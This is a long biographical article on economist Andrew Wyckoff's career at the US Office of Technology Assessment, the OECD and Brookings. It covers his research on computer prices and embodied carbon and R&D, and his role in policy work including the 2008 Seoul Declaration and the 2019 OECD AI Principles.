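# Andrew Wyckoff: A Career in Technology Policy from the US Office of Technology Assessment to the OECD and Brookings

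## How did Wyckoff enter US science and technology policy?

Andrew W. Wyckoff is an American economist who directed the science, technology and innovation work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for more than a decade, until he retired in July 2023. In 2019, the OECD adopted its AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence. His directorate also worked on standards for broadband, for protecting children online and for government access to personal data. Several of these standards became the basis of G7 and G20 agreements, according to *Andrew Wyckoff*, his biography on the website of Brookings, the Washington research institute where he is now a nonresident fellow.

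The OECD is a Paris-based body of mostly rich democracies. It compares its members' policies, gathers statistics and sets standards. Member governments make the decisions, while a permanent staff, the Secretariat, does the research and writes the drafts. Wyckoff spent most of his career in the Secretariat.

Before that he worked in Washington, where his best-documented employer was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress founded OTA in 1972 to advise it on technology and closed it in 1995. The office had about 200 employees. George Brown, a California congressman who took part in the first discussions about it in the 1960s, said in a speech reprinted in OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) that Congress wanted its own technical expertise so that it would not depend on information from the executive branch.

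### Education and first jobs

Wyckoff has a Bachelor of Arts in economics, with honors, from the University of Vermont and a Master of Public Policy from Harvard's John F. Kennedy School of Government. The Brookings page gives Vermont in its running text but "University of Virginia" in its education list. Virginia looks like a data-entry slip, because every other biography gives Vermont: Georgetown University's *Andrew Wyckoff*, two versions from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank (ITIF's *Andrew Wyckoff*, from his years as director, and *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, from after them), and the speaker's biography for the 2014 meeting of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF). These texts share so much wording that they probably descend from one original, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. None of the biographies dates either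 degree.

The older ITIF biography has the most specific list of his early jobs: program manager at OTA, economist at the National Science Foundation (the federal agency that funds basic research), and programmer at Brookings. The list seems to be in reverse chronological order, which would make the Brookings job the first. What he programmed there, and for whom, is unknown, as are the dates and duties of his National Science Foundation job.

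OTA printed the names of its staff at the front of its reports, and these show that Wyckoff was an analyst there by September 1989. If the list of jobs is in reverse chronological order, he worked at Brookings and the science foundation before that date, though a stint at the foundation in the early 1990s is also possible.

### How an OTA study worked

Any committee chairman could request a study, as could OTA's governing board or its director. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1995), most requests came jointly from a committee's chairman and its senior minority member. The board, made up of six senators and six representatives with equal numbers from each party, then decided whether the work could go ahead. A full assessment took one to two years. A staff team from several disciplines did the research, an outside panel advised, and the board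 reviewed the report before release.

The panels mixed experts with interested parties. For the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multinationals and the National Interest* (1993), a Stanford law professor chaired a panel that included executives from Merck, Motorola and Ford, an officer of a newspaper union and an editor at *Rolling Stone*. OTA took full responsibility for the report and printed a standard notice that panel members did not necessarily approve or endorse it.

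The sequel, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multinationals and the U.S. Technology Base* (1994), described three strategies that US policy "might pursue" and left the choice to Congress. The government could try to extend multilateral trade agreements to cover barriers to investment. It could give foreign companies equal treatment only where American companies had comparable access abroad, and attach conditions otherwise. Or it could combine multilateral negotiation with domestic measures. Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired OTA's board in 1995, said the office took pride in reports that both an issue's defenders and its detractors cited.

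Wyckoff's two early reports for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were background papers, a lighter kind of report that had outside reviewers instead of a panel. Both reused research from a large 1988 OTA study of the American economy. He was the only analyst under the project director, Henry Kelly, on the first, *Statistical Needs for a Changing U.S. Economy* (1989). A Senate subcommittee had asked where better data would improve economic policy. OTA found that federal statistics were weakest where the economy was changing fastest, in computers, trade and services. It also found that the Office of Management and Budget was legally required to coordinate the statistical agencies but was not doing so effectively. For example, the Department of Agriculture spent 6.7 times as much on statistics as the Department of Education, and nobody in government was responsible for asking whether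 that was the right ratio.

### The energy report of 1990

The second paper, *Energy Use and the U.S. Economy* (1990), from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), lists Wyckoff as project director and Stephen D. Casler as contributor. OTA published its reports under its own name, so "project director" is about as close as its credits come to naming an author. The paper is therefore the strongest evidence of what Wyckoff could do at this stage.

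The request came from the energy subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and it concerned a puzzling change in American energy use. From 1950 to 1971, energy use and gross domestic product (GDP) both grew by 3.5 percent a year, and people had come to assume that one required the other. But between 1972 and 1985, energy use rose by only 0.3 percent a year, even though GDP grew by 39 percent and the country added 20 million homes and 50 million vehicles. Wyckoff's team thought more efficient use of energy explained only part of this change, although some observers thought it explained all of it.

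To separate the causes they used input–output analysis, a method that uses tables of what industries buy from one another to trace everything needed to make a product. In textbook notation, let $A$ be the table of inputs that each industry buys per dollar of its output, $y$ the purchases of final buyers such as households and government, and $e$ the energy that each industry uses directly per dollar of output. Total output $x$ has to cover both the final purchases and what industries buy from each other:

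$$x = Ax + y, \quad \text{so} \quad x = (I-A)^{-1}y$$

The energy that industry uses is then $e(I-A)^{-1}y$. Changes in what people buy alter $y$, while changes in how firms make things, which OTA called the "production recipe", alter $A$ or $e$. An analyst can hold one at its 1972 value, set the other to its 1985 value, and see how much energy use changes.

The method also counts energy that ordinary accounts attribute elsewhere. Assembling all the motor vehicles made in 1985 took about 0.23 quadrillion British thermal units of energy, while making the steel, rubber, glass and plastic for them took another 1.22 quadrillion. Roughly five-sixths of the energy was therefore used before assembly. Some of it was used abroad. If an American car has a Japanese steel axle, a count of American energy use omits the energy used to make the axle. Most of the paper's calculations counted only direct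 energy imports, such as barrels of oil, but OTA noted that the energy embodied in imported goods mattered more as production crossed borders. Wyckoff took up the same problem in his later economic research.

Energy use changed little because economic growth pushed it up while better efficiency and a shift from heavy industry towards services and light manufacturing pushed it down by nearly as much. OTA did not try to explain why those changes happened. This is a serious limitation because energy prices changed enormously in these years, and a price rise can cause both better efficiency and a move out of heavy industry.

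The trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal covered the paper in *OIL, ECONOMIC GROWTH NO LONGER IN LOCK STEP* (1990), which opened with the claim that the health of the US economy no longer depended heavily on energy use. This claim was stronger than OTA's findings. From 1986 to 1988, energy use and GDP again grew almost in parallel, at 3.9 and 4.1 percent a year, and one of the paper's stated purposes was to explain why the earlier trend had stopped.

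### A program director in OTA's last year

The staff list for fiscal year 1995 (October 1994 to September 1995) shows Wyckoff in a much bigger job, as director of the Industry, Telecommunications, and Commerce Program. It was one of OTA's six research programs and had a staff of about thirty. His biographies call him a "program manager", OTA's own term for such posts until about 1993, and most of them replace "Industry" with "Information" or "IT" in the program's name. The program covered industrial competitiveness, international trade, telecommunications and computing, and the effects of technology on jobs.

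He can't have held the post for much more than a year, because in September 1994 the program had an acting director, Peter Blair, and Wyckoff was not on the staff list. Blair knew Wyckoff, having been the program manager for both earlier papers.

The agenda was also largely set before he arrived. At the end of September 1994 the program had eight studies under way, including ones on wireless networks, information technology in health care, and the use of computers to detect money laundering. All but one, on jobs and productivity in services, have a matching title among the reports OTA released in fiscal 1995. Wyckoff deserves some credit for getting these studies finished under bad conditions, but other people had started them, and each OTA study had its own project director.

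The conditions were bad because Congress was abolishing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and wanted to balance the budget. In December the Senate Republican caucus voted to eliminate OTA. Connie Mack, a co-author of the caucus report, then became chairman of the Senate subcommittee that wrote the legislative branch's budget. Closing OTA would save little, since it took less than 1 percent of that budget, but by its own account the agency had become a symbol of the leadership's ability to shrink government.

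There were also arguments on the merits. Ron Packard, Mack's counterpart in the House, held that Congress could get the same information elsewhere. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, praised the quality of the work but worried that it did not keep pace with the "Congressional rhythm". His concern was understandable, since a typical study took up to two years, the full length of a Congress. Brown answered that complex questions take time, and that no other congressional agency combined technical staff, balanced outside panels and a bipartisan board. Most of this record comes from OTA and its supporters, who thought the decision was foolish.

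An amendment to keep funding OTA failed on a tied vote in the conference committee that settled the differences between the House and Senate. The office closed on September 29, 1995. Its staff had worked to the last day and completed 61 reports, a record for one year. Congress later rebuilt part of OTA's function inside its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

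### Did he join the OECD in 1995?

The closure seems to explain Wyckoff's next move neatly. Georgetown University and the newer ITIF biography both have him joining the OECD in 1995, after his jobs in Washington. But the advisory panels of OTA's two reports on multinational companies don't fit. Here is the sequence in order of date:

| Date | Wyckoff's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | Analyst, OTA | Office of Technology Assessment, statistics paper |
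| June 1990 | Project director, OTA | Office of Technology Assessment, energy paper |
| September 1993 | Head of the Economic Analysis section, OECD | Office of Technology Assessment, first multinationals report |
| September 1994 | Head of the Economic Analysis section, OECD | Office of Technology Assessment, second multinationals report |
| Fiscal year 1995 | Program director, OTA | Office of Technology Assessment, last annual report |
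| 1995 | Joins the OECD | Georgetown University and ITIF biographies |

Two years before he supposedly joined the OECD, Wyckoff was already running a section of the OECD directorate he would later lead, and was advising OTA from outside.

The 1994 entry seems unlikely to have been out of date. OTA usually gave affiliations as of the time a member joined a panel, but it had revised this list since 1993, marking one member as deceased and another as retired from IBM, and adding a footnote that a third had left Ford. Even if the 1994 entry were out of date, that would not explain the 1993 entry.

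The simplest reading is that Wyckoff worked at the OECD twice. He would have left OTA for Paris between June 1990 and September 1993, come back in late 1994 or in 1995 to run the program that Blair had been looking after, and returned to the OECD when Congress closed the office. Three people who had worked on the multinationals study he advised (William Keller, Paul Doremus and Kenneth Freeman) were on his staff by then. If so, 1995 would be the year he joined the OECD for good, and the biographies simplify his career more than they misstate it.

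This remains an inference, because none of the biographies mentions an earlier period at the OECD and none of the OTA documents gives the dates he joined or left. He may also have kept some tie to the OECD during his year back in Washington, as an official on leave would. A dated curriculum vitae or an OECD personnel notice would settle the question.

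## What did he study and build as an OECD economist?

Before he became director, Wyckoff ran two divisions of the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Industry (STI). The first was the Economic Analysis and Statistics Division. From 2005 to 2009 he headed the division for Information, Computer and Communications Policy (ICCP), according to his IGF biography. None of his biographies gives dates for the statistics post. He had moved from that division to the directorate's Outlook and Country Studies Division by the time one of his papers appeared in 1996.

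A statistics division exists because countries count things differently. If France counts software as investment and Japan counts it as a running cost, comparing their investment figures is of little use. According to the ITIF biography, the division develops guidelines on method, collects statistics and analyzes them. In practice, officials from member countries first agree what to count. National statistical offices then send their figures, OECD staff convert these to a common format, and economists use the results to study questions that no single country's data could answer.

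Unlike OTA's reports, OECD working papers name their authors, who are solely responsible for the opinions in them. Wyckoff's research at the OECD is therefore easier to identify, although he wrote most of it with colleagues.

### Computer prices

One of his papers from the 1990s examined official figures that looked comparable but weren't. To measure growth in output, statisticians have to remove the effect of price changes, which is difficult with computers because they keep improving. Suppose a factory sells the same number of computers at the same price two years running, but the second year's machines are twice as fast. A statistical office that ignores speed will record no growth, while one that treats doubled speed as a halved price will record twice the output, and twice the productivity if the workforce is unchanged.

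Wyckoff (1995), in *The Impact Of Computer Prices On International Comparisons Of Labour Productivity*, examined how nine OECD countries measured prices in their office and computing machinery industries. He concluded that their price indexes differed largely because they adjusted for quality in different ways. He then replaced each country's index with the American one and recalculated productivity growth for the 1980s. For several countries, the growth rate changed by more than a factor of ten. He advised against using official data to compare the industry's productivity across countries, and urged caution even with the broader machinery sectors that contain it.

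The test shows that the comparisons were unreliable, but not that the American index was right for every country, since prices may really have fallen more slowly in a country that mostly made typewriters. Schreyer (2002), in *Computer Price Indices and International Growth and Productivity Comparisons*, was still working out how such differences between price indices affected measured economic growth.

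### Carbon in imported goods

OTA's 1990 energy paper had pointed out that a count of American energy use misses the energy used abroad to make imported parts. Wyckoff and Joseph Roop applied this idea to carbon emissions, which became his best-known line of research.

The calculation is the same input–output analysis as in the energy paper, with carbon in place of energy. The carbon embodied in a dollar of each industry's product is

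$$f = e(I-A)^{-1}$$

As before, $A$ is the table of inputs per dollar of output, with selling industries in the rows and buying industries in the columns, while $e$ is now each industry's direct carbon emissions per dollar of output. $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and is the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The exponent $-1$ means the matrix inverse. $f$ is a row of numbers giving the total carbon emitted per dollar of each product, including emissions from its suppliers.

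The inverse does the tracing, because it equals an endless sum:

$$(I-A)^{-1} = I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

The term $I$ stands for the product itself, $A$ for its inputs, $A^2$ for the inputs to those inputs, and so on.

An invented economy with two industries makes this concrete. Steel emits 2 kg of carbon per dollar of output and car-making emits 0.1 kg. Each dollar of cars needs $0.20 of steel, and there are no other purchases between industries. With steel listed first,

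$$f = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Making a dollar's worth of cars emits 0.1 kg of carbon at the car factory and 0.4 kg in producing the steel, or 0.5 kg in all. So $1 million of imported cars embodies 500 tonnes of carbon, compared with 100 tonnes if only the car factory is counted.

This matters for climate policy because national targets usually cover only emissions inside a country's borders. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked developed countries as a group to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5 percent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. If the country in the example made its own steel and cars, it could close its steel mills, import the steel, and report a fall in emissions from 500 tonnes to 100 per million dollars of cars. Global emissions would not fall, and they would rise if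 the foreign mills were dirtier.

Wyckoff and Roop (1994), in *The embodiment of carbon in imports of manufactured products*, raised this problem more than three years before Kyoto. To see whether carbon-rich imports were large enough to matter, they estimated the carbon embodied in the manufactured imports of Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It came to about 13 percent of these countries' total carbon emissions.

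The 13 percent is large, but it measures how much carbon lay outside the reach of domestic targets. Carbon leakage, the extra emissions abroad that a climate policy causes, can't be measured from one year's trade figures, and most of these goods would have crossed borders with or without a climate policy. The figure also covers only imports, so a country that exported just as much embodied carbon would still show a high figure. Some of the trade was between rich countries that any climate agreement would probably include.

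In *Carbon Dioxide Emissions Embodied in International Trade of Goods*, Ahmad and Wyckoff (2003) returned to the question with data for 24 countries. They combined the OECD's input–output tables and trade data with emissions figures from the International Energy Agency. This time they could compare exports with imports. Yamano (2008), in *CO2 emissions embodied in international trade in goods*, summarized their finding that in 1995 the emissions needed to satisfy demand in OECD countries were 5 percent higher than the emissions those countries produced. The gap was about as large as the entire cut required under the Kyoto Protocol. However, this was the gap in a single year, and it would have to grow to undermine a target measured against 1990.

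There is some evidence that it did. *The Measurement of CO2 Embodiments in International Trade*, a later OECD study, found that 21 OECD countries were net importers of embodied carbon dioxide in the early 2000s, and that the deficit had widened for 16 countries in the late 1990s. Yamano attributed 80 percent of the world's surplus to Russia, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa.

### When a trading partner has no data

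The formula requires a table $A$ and emissions $e$ for every exporting country, but many countries had no usable table. OECD economists filled the gaps with data from a country they thought similar. Nadim Ahmad, Wyckoff's colleague and co-author, gives the clearest account in *Environmental Spill Overs* (2002), a forerunner to the 2003 paper. He had tables for 19 countries and published experimental results for seven. He assigned Mexico the Czech Republic's emissions profile, and he used Norway's emissions per dollar for mining and oil refining in countries outside the OECD.

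Some of these choices affected the results much more than others. Tripling the Norwegian figure raised the seven countries' total imported emissions by only 5 percent. Giving Mexico an average OECD profile would have cut the American total by about 10 percent. Treating every country without a table as if it were as clean as the OECD average would have cut imported emissions for the United States and Japan by about 30 percent. Ahmad considered this result an extreme lower bound, since OECD economies were among the most technologically advanced.

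The trade data covered goods but not services, so he assumed that emissions embodied in imported and exported services canceled out. The method also assumed that everything an industry sold produced the same emissions per dollar. With only 17 industries, each average covered very different products.

The results still varied widely among the seven countries. Carbon dioxide embodied in manufactured imports equaled more than 60 percent of France's domestic emissions but only about 15 percent of Australia's. France traded a great deal and got over three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, which kept its domestic emissions low. Australia produced and exported carbon-intensive goods, and much of what it imported came from countries with cleaner industry.

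Ahmad wanted governments to keep a second set of accounts that assign emissions to the country where people consume the goods. This would remove the reward for moving a steel mill abroad and would favor clean producers wherever they were. An obvious objection is that a government can regulate its own power stations but not China's, so its total would depend partly on emissions it can't control. Ahmad's own worry was that the data needed to do this properly did not yet exist. *Embodied carbon in trade (2015)*, a survey of the research, still listed it as an open question whether Chinese producers or foreign consumers were responsible for the emissions from China's export industries.

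Wyckoff and Roop's 1994 paper was early, though the survey traces the debate back to the 1970s. Other researchers used the paper, and the bibliographic index EconPapers lists 137 citations of it. Before the 2003 paper, Ahmad had already worked out the equations and run a version alone, citing the 1994 article as a precedent. A reasonable guess is that Wyckoff supplied the original question and Ahmad much of the calculation.

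### Research carried by machines

The same algebra works for anything measured per dollar of output. If $e$ is spending on research and development (R&D) instead of carbon, $f$ gives the R&D behind a product and its inputs. Papaconstantinou, Sakurai and Wyckoff (1996), in *Embodied Technology Diffusion*, used this to find which industries benefit from others' research. They thought governments focused too much on invention in a few high-technology industries, when most of the economic gain comes from other firms using the inventions.

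Their data covered 36 industries in ten OECD countries, in most cases from the early 1970s to about 1990. For each industry, they added up five amounts per dollar of output: the industry's own R&D and the R&D embodied in domestic components, domestic capital goods, imported components and imported capital goods.

Research was far more concentrated than its use. The top five industries did 60 to 80 percent of the R&D in most countries, and nearly all of them were in manufacturing. The main buyers of the resulting technology were in services, including health care, transport and communications. Including purchased technology also changed the ranking of countries. Japan and the United States spent about the same share of output on R&D, but Japan came out ahead on the combined measure. Smaller countries got more than half of their acquired technology from imports. The authors saw this as an argument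 against trade barriers, because a tariff on advanced equipment hurts the firms that need it. Information technology was the fastest-growing kind of acquired technology.

These numbers are less reliable than the carbon ones, partly because a dollar of R&D may produce a breakthrough or nothing, whereas a tonne of carbon is a physical quantity. Papaconstantinou and colleagues also assumed that service industries did no research of their own, which they knew was wrong. Where the data didn't show who used an import, they assumed that all users imported the same share. If a country imported 10 percent of its steel, for example, they counted 10 percent of the steel used by carmakers and 10 percent of the steel used by builders as imported.

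They also left out the suppliers of foreign suppliers, because including them would have required a single model linking many countries' tables. The OECD later built such a model. *CO2 emissions embodied in international trade and domestic final demand* describes carbon estimates from linked tables for 65 economies between 2005 and 2015. The OECD's statistics on trade in value added, which date from Wyckoff's time as director, use the same kind of table.

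### Electronic commerce

In the late 1990s there were no official figures on internet trade and no agreement on what to count. The OECD's *Measuring electronic commerce* proposed defining it as commercial transactions over open networks such as the internet, whether between businesses or with consumers, which would leave out orders sent over private company networks. The paper expressed doubt that official statistical offices could produce accurate numbers, and warned that the private firms selling estimates rarely made clear what they were counting. At a conference in Ottawa in October 1998, ministers endorsed an action plan that included work on definitions and measurement. The OECD brought businesses, officials, researchers and statisticians together to discuss the problem in April 1999.

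Wyckoff's contribution was *The Economic and Social Impacts of Electronic Commerce* (Colecchia and Wyckoff, 1999), a book about how fast online trade might grow and how it would affect business efficiency, markets, jobs and society. Its opening chapter, *Growth of Electronic Commerce (1999)*, estimated this trade at about $26 billion worldwide in 1997, up from almost nothing in 1995, and gave forecasts of $330 billion for 2001–02 and $1 trillion for 2003–05.

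The authors called these figures "very speculative" and subtitled the book *Preliminary Findings and Research Agenda*. They had chosen the figures from about a dozen estimates by consultancies and market research firms, and their choices were among the highest, partly because they wanted figures that covered the whole world and sales to businesses as well as consumers. The choice was defensible, but it meant that an OECD study relied on the kind of private data that the earlier paper had warned about.

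### The Seoul meeting

When Wyckoff moved to ICCP in 2005, he went from measuring the digital economy to helping governments agree on policy for it. The division supported the OECD's work on the information society and consumer policy. Its largest event under him was a ministerial meeting on the future of the internet economy, held in Seoul on June 17–18, 2008. According to the IGF biography, he was responsible for organizing it.

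The meeting produced the Seoul Declaration, whose text (OECD, 2008) lists 39 countries and the European Community. Nine of the countries, including India, Indonesia, Egypt and Senegal, were not OECD members at the time.

The ministers made commitments in four areas. To help digital networks converge, they promised fair competition, the widest practical broadband coverage and support for a new version of the internet's addressing system. The old version was running out of addresses. To encourage creativity, they agreed to open up public data and support research, while fighting digital piracy. On security, they agreed to protect critical infrastructure, personal data and consumers, and to study the internet's effects on children. Finally, they agreed to widen access in developing countries and for people with disabilities, and to introduce domain names in non-Latin scripts.

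Almost all of this was general. The ministers set no numerical targets in the declaration, and they called for "an appropriate balance" of laws, self-regulation and consumer empowerment without saying what the balance should be. They asked the OECD for more analysis of one of the hardest questions, what internet intermediaries should have to do about problems on their networks.

The requests to the OECD, which Wyckoff's colleagues handled, were more specific. Ministers asked for better statistics on internet use, research on how information technology affects climate change, and a check on whether the OECD's existing standards on privacy, security and consumer protection still suited the technology. They also asked for a review of progress within three years. The OECD's *Review of the Seoul Declaration for the Future of the Internet Economy* covered seven themes, including high-speed access,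 cybersecurity and privacy, and the "data-driven Internet economy".

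## What did he do as OECD director for science, technology and innovation?

Wyckoff ran the STI directorate, later renamed Science, Technology and Innovation, from July 2009 to July 2023, according to the CV that Brookings posted when he joined it in September 2023. He appears to have succeeded Susanne Huttner. The OECD's annual reports list her as director in April 2008 (OECD, 2008) and Wyckoff as acting director in May 2009 (OECD, 2009). In between, he spent two months as deputy director.

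The curriculum vitae also confirms that he worked at the OECD twice, from 1990 to October 1994 and again from November 1995.

### What a director can decide

By the end of his term, Wyckoff had 200 staff and a budget of €20 million a year. The whole OECD had about 2,500 staff and a budget of €303 million in 2009. The directorate supported six committees of national officials and 11 working parties. He also led the OECD's delegation to G7 and G20 meetings on the digital economy.

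But he couldn't set his own work program. In February 2010, according to the OECD's *Programme of Work and Budget 2011-2012* (2010), the Secretariat asked national delegations to rank seven proposed groups of projects on science and innovation policy. Twenty-three delegations cast equally weighted votes and ranked statistics first by a wide margin. Wyckoff circulated a background paper to help delegates understand the budget. The committee of national officials then discussed the ranking, adjusted the projects and approved the plan, which went to the OECD's Budget Committee.

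The votes mattered less than this suggests, because about half of the planned money was voluntary contributions, which governments and other donors give on top of the core budget. The group of projects that included reviews of individual countries' innovation policies came last in the vote but had the second-largest planned spending, €1.13 million a year, all from contributions the OECD had yet to raise. A director who was good at finding sponsors therefore had more freedom than the formal procedure suggests. Germany's labor ministry, for example, later supported the directorate's research on AI and jobs.

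He had less freedom over standards, which are adopted by the OECD Council, where every member government sits. The AI Principles took the form of a Recommendation, a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to follow, rather than a Decision, which is legally binding on members. Wyckoff's staff could choose the evidence and propose the wording, but governments had to agree to the result. Within the Secretariat, he also had superiors in the Secretary-General and, from 2019, a deputy, Ulrik Knudsen, whose portfolio included science, technology and innovation, according to an OECD announcement.

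### The Innovation Strategy

Wyckoff inherited his first big program, the Innovation Strategy, which ministers had endorsed in May 2007 and which he began managing as deputy director in late 2008. Its purpose was to work out how governments should encourage innovation in every field of policy, from education to tax. In a February 2010 talk at RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, he described it as the largest cross-department project the OECD had ever undertaken, with ten committees and seven directorates, according to RIETI's summary, *OECD Innovation Strategy* (2010). He said that no directorate led the others, although the final report's acknowledgements list a team of authors from STI.

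That report, OECD (2010), told governments that innovation policy should cover much more than research and development. Firms in several countries were investing as much in intangible assets, such as software, databases and skills, as in equipment and buildings. By the OECD's preliminary estimates, intangible investment and multifactor productivity growth together accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of labor productivity growth in Austria, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1995 to 2006.

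The OECD concluded that innovation was the main driver of growth there. That is a generous reading, because multifactor productivity is whatever growth is left over once economists have counted labor and capital. It includes the effects of new technology, but also measurement errors and anything else left out of the accounts.

The advice was that governments recovering from the financial crisis should protect spending on research and education, and use public purchasing, standards and regulation to create demand for new products. At RIETI, Wyckoff gave the example of Denmark, where stricter building codes had created demand for energy-efficient technology. He also wanted policy to distinguish young firms from small ones, since young firms will try ideas that would threaten an older company's profits. Record companies had been reluctant to sell music online, and it took an outsider, Apple,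 to do it.

He told the same audience that countries need to absorb others' innovations as well as produce their own, the theme of his 1996 paper on embodied technology. He also admitted that the draft did not put enough stress on the need for government to get out of the way.

### Intangible assets and trade statistics

The next project studied intangible assets, which it called "knowledge-based capital". The Innovation Strategy had not solved the problem of measuring them. A database or a design can earn money for years, as a machine does, but it is much harder to value. From February 2011 to November 2013, Wyckoff also worked on related questions outside the OECD as co-chair of a US National Academies panel on developing future indicators of science, technology and innovation.

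The work on global supply chains produced new statistics on trade in value added. Suppose a country imports $450 of parts, assembles them into a phone and exports it for $500. Ordinary trade statistics count $500 as the country's exports, although it added only $50 of value. The value-added statistics attribute the other $450 to the countries that produced the parts and their inputs. They use the same input–output calculation as Wyckoff's carbon research, but trace income instead of emissions.

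His unit had developed and first released the OECD's common-format input–output tables in the early 1990s, according to his CV. Of the programs he oversaw, this one has the clearest link to his own research.

### Going Digital

After projects on new production technologies and on data, the directorate turned to Going Digital, which looked at how digital technology was changing every area of government policy. The project ran in four two-year phases. According to Brookings, the first was a broad assessment and later ones concentrated on AI and data governance. Dirk Pilat, Wyckoff's deputy, helped coordinate the project, according to NIESR's *Dirk Pilat*. Going Digital led to the AI Principles and, in 2021, to Recommendations on broadband and on protecting children online.

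It also led to the 2022 Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities, which concerns the terms on which governments may obtain data from companies, for instance for policing or national security. This is an unusually sensitive subject for an economic organization. Unlike a Recommendation, a declaration is adopted by the governments listed in it rather than through the Council, and it usually sets out general principles or long-term goals.

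Some of the job had little to do with digital policy. The world's steel mills could produce far more than customers wanted, and STI hosted the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, where governments discussed the problem. Wyckoff represented the OECD in G7 and G20 work on the issue. From 2019 to 2021 he also sat on a commission on health and growing up in a digital world, set up by the Financial Times and the medical journal The Lancet. He chaired its working group on the readiness of health and information technology systems.

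### How governments made the AI Principles

The OECD's work on AI began in 2016, when Japan hosted a G7 meeting of information technology ministers. Jerry Sheehan of the OECD told Japan SPOTLIGHT that it started "with a good push from Japan", and Wyckoff dated it to the same meeting. The OECD held a forum on AI that year and a conference in 2017, while its staff studied the technology, its economic effects and what governments were doing about it. The Secretariat did most of the work at this stage, so this was when Wyckoff had the most control.

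According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the committee of national officials for digital policy agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. Its more than 50 members came from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. They agreed on a description of what an AI system is and the stages of its life, which the OECD published in its working paper series, *Documents de travail de l'OCDE sur l'économie numérique*.

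The committee drafted a Recommendation from the group's final paper and approved the draft at a special meeting on March 14–15, 2019. The Council adopted it on May 22. All 36 member countries at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In June, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The process took eight months from the first expert meeting to adoption, which is quick for an agreement among 42 governments.

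Five of the ten principles concern how people should build and use AI:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should be able to understand and challenge its results.
- Systems should be secure and safe throughout their lives.
- The people and organizations behind a system should be accountable for how it works.

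The other five are for governments, which should invest in AI research, support the data and computing infrastructure it needs, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change and cooperate with each other. The Principles are broad. The transparency principle, for example, calls for information "appropriate to the context", which leaves open how much a bank must tell someone whose loan application its software has rejected. Governments revised the Principles in 2024, after Wyckoff left, mainly to take account of generative AI.

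It is hard to tell how much of the 2019 text was Wyckoff's work. The official history names nobody from the Secretariat. Karine Perset and Audrey Plonk presented the work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *The Multinational Artificial Intelligence Landscape*. Plonk headed the Digital Economy Policy Division from 2019 to 2023, according to the OECD's *Audrey Plonk*, so she probably worked more on applying the Principles than on writing them.

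In 2023 Japan awarded Wyckoff the Order of the Rising Sun for promoting digital economy policy "and other policies of Japan through the OECD", according to his curriculum vitae. Japan, which had pushed for the AI work, evidently valued his help, though the wording in his curriculum vitae doesn't mention AI.

### Putting the Principles into practice

The Council had asked for practical guidance and a forum for exchanging information. In February 2020 the OECD launched the AI Policy Observatory, a website with a database of national AI policies. Twice a year the OECD invites an official contact in each participating country to report new policies. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to OECD (2024), a report to the Council on how governments had applied the Principles. The database shows clearly what governments are trying, but it is much less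 useful for judging which policies work, because few governments were evaluating their AI strategies at the time.

STI also hosted the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a G7 initiative that started in June 2020. GPAI had its own members, and Wyckoff put their number at 25 in an interview in about 2022. It remained a separate body until it combined with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

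In slides for a March 2022 roundtable, *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (Wyckoff, 2022), Wyckoff presented a framework for classifying AI systems by the people they affect, the economic setting, the data, the model and the task. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, from about the same time, he justified the framework by saying that governments shouldn't treat an AI movie recommendation like an AI recommendation on a criminal sentence. The two systems might use similar models, but a defendant can't opt out of a sentence the way a viewer can ignore a bad suggestion. The framework's criteria include whether users have a choice and a means of redress.

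The slides also set out a procedure for managing risk at each stage of a system's life. Those following it first define which principles apply and who is affected, then assess the risks, reduce them, monitor the results and have someone verify the work. Wyckoff noted that many small risks can add up to a large one. He hoped that a shared procedure would let countries with different laws recognize one another's assessments. He later argued for a more general version of this idea in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025).

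Another plan was a tracker that would collect news reports of AI incidents worldwide, so that governments could base their policies on actual harms as well as hypothetical ones. This is sensible, but news reports are a skewed sample. Journalists are more likely to report on a chatbot that insults a customer than on hiring software that rejects qualified people, which may never be discovered.

### His views on AI and work

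Wyckoff was fairly optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. He told The Innovator that the evidence from the previous ten years did not show an overall fall in employment or wages in occupations exposed to AI. He expected the technology to change what people do at work more than whether they have work. He was more worried that only about 7 to 10 percent of firms had adopted AI, and that the gap between leading companies and the rest might be adding to inequality. He thought cloud services might help because a small firm could use AI without building its own IT department.

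His evidence dates from a time when few firms used AI and the systems were much less capable, so it is of limited use for judging the effects of later systems.

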